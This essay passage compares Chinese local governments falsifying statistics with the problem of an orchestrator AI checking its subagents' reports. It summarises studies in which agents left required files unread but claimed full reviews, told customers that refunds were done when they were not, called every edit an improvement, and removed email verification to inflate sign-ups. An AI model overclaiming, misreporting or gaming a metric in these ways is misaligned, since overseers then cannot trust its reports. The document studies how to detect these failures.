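A third reform concerned gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces. From 1985, provinces calculated their own GDP, and their combined total often exceeded the national figure, according to gov.cn, the Chinese government's website. The statistics bureau blamed differences in accounting methods. Lee, a journalist at the South China Morning Post, points out that local governments had strong incentives to inflate their figures because promotions depended on them.

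The bureau took over the calculation of provincial GDP, starting with the 2019 figures. South China Morning Post's *China to unify regional economic data calculation from early 2020* traces the change to 2004 and says the top leadership endorsed it in 2017. All 31 provinces also revised their GDP for 2018, and Lee counted at least 12 that lowered it. As many as 19 may have raised it, so exaggeration was probably not the only problem with the old figures.

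Since the reform, the provincial total has been slightly smaller than the national one. The National Bureau of Statistics' *Brief Introduction* to its yearbook explains that some activities count only at the national level. When separate offices made the calculations, a provincial total above the national one was a sign that something was wrong. Now that one office leads both, the totals should roughly match even if the figures from firms are false, so the match is weaker evidence of success than it seems.

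Some of those figures are false. Xinhua's *中央层面整治形式主义为基层减负专项工作机制办公室 中央纪委办公厅公开通报3起整治形式主义为基层减负典型问题* (2026) gives the findings of a party investigation published that November. The city of Cangzhou, in Hebei, set high growth targets for its counties and scored their results without verifying them. Qing county, which had a target for online sales, told some firms to over-report and fabricated financial records for them. Investigators examined five of the larger firms and found that four had exaggerated their figures.

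Direct reporting removes the handoffs between a firm and Beijing, but a county can still tell the firm what to write. In a similar case in Yunnan, the South Korean broadcaster SBS reported that 34 industrial firms in one county overstated their output by a total of 3.5 billion yuan between 2022 and 2024, after the province began ranking its 129 counties every quarter. Under revised rules that took effect on 1 December 2026, firms that seriously falsify statistics stay on a public list for one to three years, up from one year, according to National Business Daily. This penalty gives firms a reason to refuse to falsify their figures, although in Qing county the instructions came from the government.

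The Qing county investigation also illustrates how much a tiny sample can tell an outsider. If only a fifth of the firms had exaggerated, the chance of finding four or more among five chosen at random would have been less than 1 per cent. (Investigators may of course have picked firms they already suspected.)

In Baotou, in Inner Mongolia, a district let companies present finished gas pipes at 15 housing estates as a new project. City and district departments reviewed the application but missed the fraud. A single site visit could have exposed it, but nobody made one when assessing the investment, and the project received 39 million yuan in state bond money.

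Some frauds would survive a simple check against outside evidence. According to Wei (2026), *Just how far are China's local officials going in falsifying performance data?*, the southern city of Nanning inflated its 2024 revenue by 2.83 billion yuan. State-owned companies paid the city for land it had given them for free, and the city returned the money as compensation. It used one plot in 18 such transactions. Bank records would have confirmed that every payment was real, so an auditor also had to trace the money back to the companies. The authorities publicised all these cases as warnings, so they don't show how common false figures are.

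### What an orchestrator can inspect

An orchestrator can have much better access to its subagents' work than Beijing had to the communes' work. The software that runs a subagent can log every file it opens and every command it runs, and the subagent normally cannot keep a second version of the log.

| Check | What it can find | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the full record | Files the subagent never opened, doubts it left out | The record may not fit in the orchestrator's context window |
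| Opening the source files | Omissions and misread figures | A copy of the subagent may misread them in the same way |
| Running tests | Code that does not work | The tests may be wrong or incomplete |
| Repeating a sample of the work | Common errors | It will usually miss a rare one |

Some checks on the record require very little work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents had to review sets of files, and in 67.9 per cent of runs they left at least one required file completely unread. In 59 to 96 per cent of these incomplete runs, depending on the model, the agent wrote a misleading report, either claiming a full review or not mentioning the gap. A simple program could have found the unread files by comparing the list of required files with the list of opened ones, without judging the quality of the review. Agents that overclaimed were also more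 likely to miss defects that the researchers had planted.

If five subagents each produced a record of 150,000 tokens, the orchestrator would have to read 750,000 tokens to check everything, and it would lose most of the benefit of delegating the work.

Sampling is cheaper. If a share w of the items in a report is wrong and the orchestrator rechecks m of them at random, the chance that it finds at least one error is about

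1 − (1 − w)^m

Rechecking ten items at random will find at least one error 89 per cent of the time if a fifth of the items are wrong, but only 10 per cent of the time if one in a hundred is. Sampling is therefore good for catching a careless subagent but not for finding one missing fact. If just one of the finance subagent's forty documents mentions the acquisition, an orchestrator that opens four at random has a 10 per cent chance of seeing it. Opening the annual report every time would work better.

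### Outside evidence compared with another model's opinion

Many developers ask a second model to read the record and judge whether the agent succeeded. This often works badly when the record contains no proof of success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 customer-service conversations from eight families of models. Advani uses the term "false success" for cases such as an agent telling a customer that it has processed a refund when the database shows no refund.

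Advani tested five models as judges, using several sets of instructions, and measured how well they told false successes from real ones on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. No judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to count a task as a success when the closing message was confident. A simple program that counted words and short phrases scored 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data. But it was trained on conversations whose outcomes had already been determined from the database, so it too depended on outside evidence.

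False success was much rarer when someone else could see the result. It made up 45 per cent of failures in the airline tasks and 47 per cent in the retail tasks, but 3 per cent in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could independently check the state of the system. As Advani acknowledges, telecom was the only such setting and may have differed in other ways. Still, the pattern fits the idea that reporters make fewer false claims when someone can contradict them.

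*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) compared three ways of deciding whether to keep an agent's edits. The agent repeatedly edited a website to attract more sign-ups. After each edit, a simulator the agent could not access calculated how many people would sign up. In the first method, the system kept any edit the agent called an improvement. In the second, a stronger model decided after reading the files, the changes and its own past verdicts. In the third, the system kept an edit only if simulated sign-ups rose.

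| Who decided | Kept edits that did not help | Sign-ups at the end (33 at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 56% | 77 |
| A stronger model | 44% | 87 |
| The simulator's count | 0%, by design | 113 |

In all 54 rounds, the agent reported that its edit was an improvement. The stronger model was more sceptical, but it also rejected 38 per cent of the edits that would have helped. Its reasons were often sensible. For example, it approved a new styled banner with a list of benefits, but the banner made the page heavier and reduced sign-ups by 23.

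Park and Choi then gave the same judge a task with five requirements that it could check in the files, such as an email field and a text of 40 to 80 words. The judge no longer accepted any unproductive edits, which suggests that it had failed on the first task because of missing evidence rather than poor judgment. The experiment was only a pilot, with three runs of six rounds for each arrangement, and it used a simple rule-based simulator instead of real customers.

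Larger experiments on code also favour checks that run the work. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 17 ways of checking on seven coding models. In four of these methods, a separate critic model started with a fresh context, ran its own tests on the finished work and sent its findings back for repair. On tasks done through text commands, this raised the success rate by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points and cost 13 to 25 per cent more. Telling the agent to recheck its own work raised the success rate by 0.7 to 6.0 points, and the versions that rejected the agent's first attempt to finish cost 60 to 76 per cent more.

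In one task, an agent wrote a pattern to find dates in log files, tested it and declared the work done. The critic tried a line in which the date came before the internet address, and the pattern missed it. The agent then fixed the pattern and passed. Checks can also spoil good work. Another agent, told to recheck before finishing, published test content to a code repository and left it there. It failed a task it had passed without the recheck.

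The critic was Qwen3.7-Plus, a relatively cheap model. On the text-command tasks, its reviews helped Qwen3.7-Max, from the same family, more than they helped any other model. On a second set of coding tasks, they hardly helped Qwen3.7-Max. So a model from the same family can be a useful checker, at least when it can both read and run the work.

Letting the critic read the agent's full record as well as its changes helped on the text-command tasks, but not consistently on the others, and it made the critic 29 to 43 per cent more expensive. Adding more critics brought smaller gains, with success rising from 62.7 per cent with one critic to 65.8 per cent with four. Every critic in the study could run its own tests, so Zhang and colleagues did not measure the benefit of testing separately from that of a second opinion.

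*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) makes a more direct comparison. Its system turns an agent's claims into checks, runs them and saves the results so that others can repeat the checks. On 445 records of the same kind of text-command task, it judged success more accurately than the best competing method, in which a model gave a verdict. The system also found a program that the benchmark had accepted even though the program broke a condition stated in the task, and it saved a runnable example of the failure.

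Judges that look at the evidence can still be biased, as the title of *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) indicates. The paper examines confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, in agents that judge other agents' work. Its instructions tell the judge to inspect the files, rerun the tests and ignore any claim that an expert has approved the result.

### Tasks without a test

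Many of the tasks that people most want to delegate have no test. A program can confirm that revenue rose 12 per cent, but not that the pump manufacturer is healthy or will still be healthy in five years. Similarly, inspectors could have weighed the 1958 harvest, but nobody could check the Xinyang counties' projections for 1959 until that year's crop had been harvested.

An orchestrator can sometimes test part of such an answer. It can check the figures behind a forecast, or apply its method to past years whose results are known. Once the outcome is known, it can at least learn which subagents to trust next time.

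A test can also measure the wrong thing. In Park and Choi's experiment, the agent removed the step where new users confirmed their email addresses. Sign-ups rose, so the simulator counted this as an improvement, but the judge objected that the extra users were unverified, and may well have been right. China's 1958 steel campaign had the same problem. Jones and Poleman report that small, primitive furnaces officially produced three million tons of steel in four months. An inspector who only weighed the metal would have confirmed a large output, but they report that little of it was of any use to modern industry.

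### Recording what would have changed a decision

When nobody can test an answer, a superior can still ask what the answer depends on. Lumbroso proposes that for every important choice, an agent should list the options, its recommendation, its reasons, its confidence and a "falsifier", meaning evidence or a changed constraint that would make it revise the recommendation. The falsifier should be stated in a form that someone else can test.

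The finance subagent might write that debt is low according to the parent company's accounts, and that it would revise that finding if the rival the company bought had large loans outside those accounts. The orchestrator could then look for those loans. This note would also have revealed the acquisition, which the two-sentence summary left out.

Lumbroso gives an example from a tool he maintains for freeing disk space. A draft record recommended switching one option off by default. A collaborator checked the code and found that the option had already been off since 2022, so they withdrew the recommendation and kept the mistake in the record. The written reason made the error easy to check, but correcting it still required somebody to open the code.

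A record can be as misleading as any other report, so Lumbroso also proposes a test. A reader who has seen only the record predicts whether a particular change to the task would change the agent's choice. The same model then repeats the task from the original instructions, once with the change and once without, and never sees the record. A county secretary could not be tested this way. Suppose the record lists hidden loans as a condition that would reverse the verdict on debt. If the model still calls debt low when such loans are added to the instructions, that condition may have had nothing to do with its choice.

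The proposal is promising, but Lumbroso has not yet tried it on any case. He says more than a thousand suitable records exist. When he and his collaborators audited ten falsifiers from their own work, they found that all ten described the consequences of a wrong choice and none described what would reverse the choice. A statement such as "We would lose a week" may be true, but a reader has nothing to look up to check it.

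Even a good record has limits. A prediction could fail because of random variation or missing context, as well as because the stated reason is false. A correct prediction shows that the record describes how the model behaves, but not that the record's premises are true, so copies of a model that all misread a table could still pass the test. An agent also cannot list a condition it never thought of. In a long chain, the next summary may drop the falsifier along with the other caveats, and higher levels then lose it unless they can open the original record.

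### An experiment on levels and access

None of these experiments varies the number of levels separately from access to the evidence. Researchers could do this with companies whose accounts are already known. Some reports would pass through one orchestrator, and others through two or four levels. In half of the chains of each length, agents at the upper levels would see only summaries, while in the rest they could also open the documents and repeat calculations. All the agents would run on the same model. Every chain would have the same total token budget, because otherwise a benefit from access might only reflect more reading.

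The researchers would plant an important fact that is easy to leave out, a false figure in one subagent's summary, and a table that the model reliably misreads. They would then count how often the final report omitted the fact, repeated the false figure, or included the misreading.

If errors increased with every level when agents saw only summaries, but not when they could open the documents, long chains would be dangerous mainly because agents lacked the evidence. If errors increased equally in both cases, extra levels would do harm that access to the documents cannot undo. If the misread table went uncorrected in every chain, even when agents could open the document, the researchers should repeat the trial with a different model at the top, or with a program that does the arithmetic.

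Detecting a fall from 20 to 12 per cent in how often one of these problems gets through would take about 330 reports under each of the two conditions. Testing whether access helps long chains 8 percentage points more than short ones would take about twice as many under each condition.
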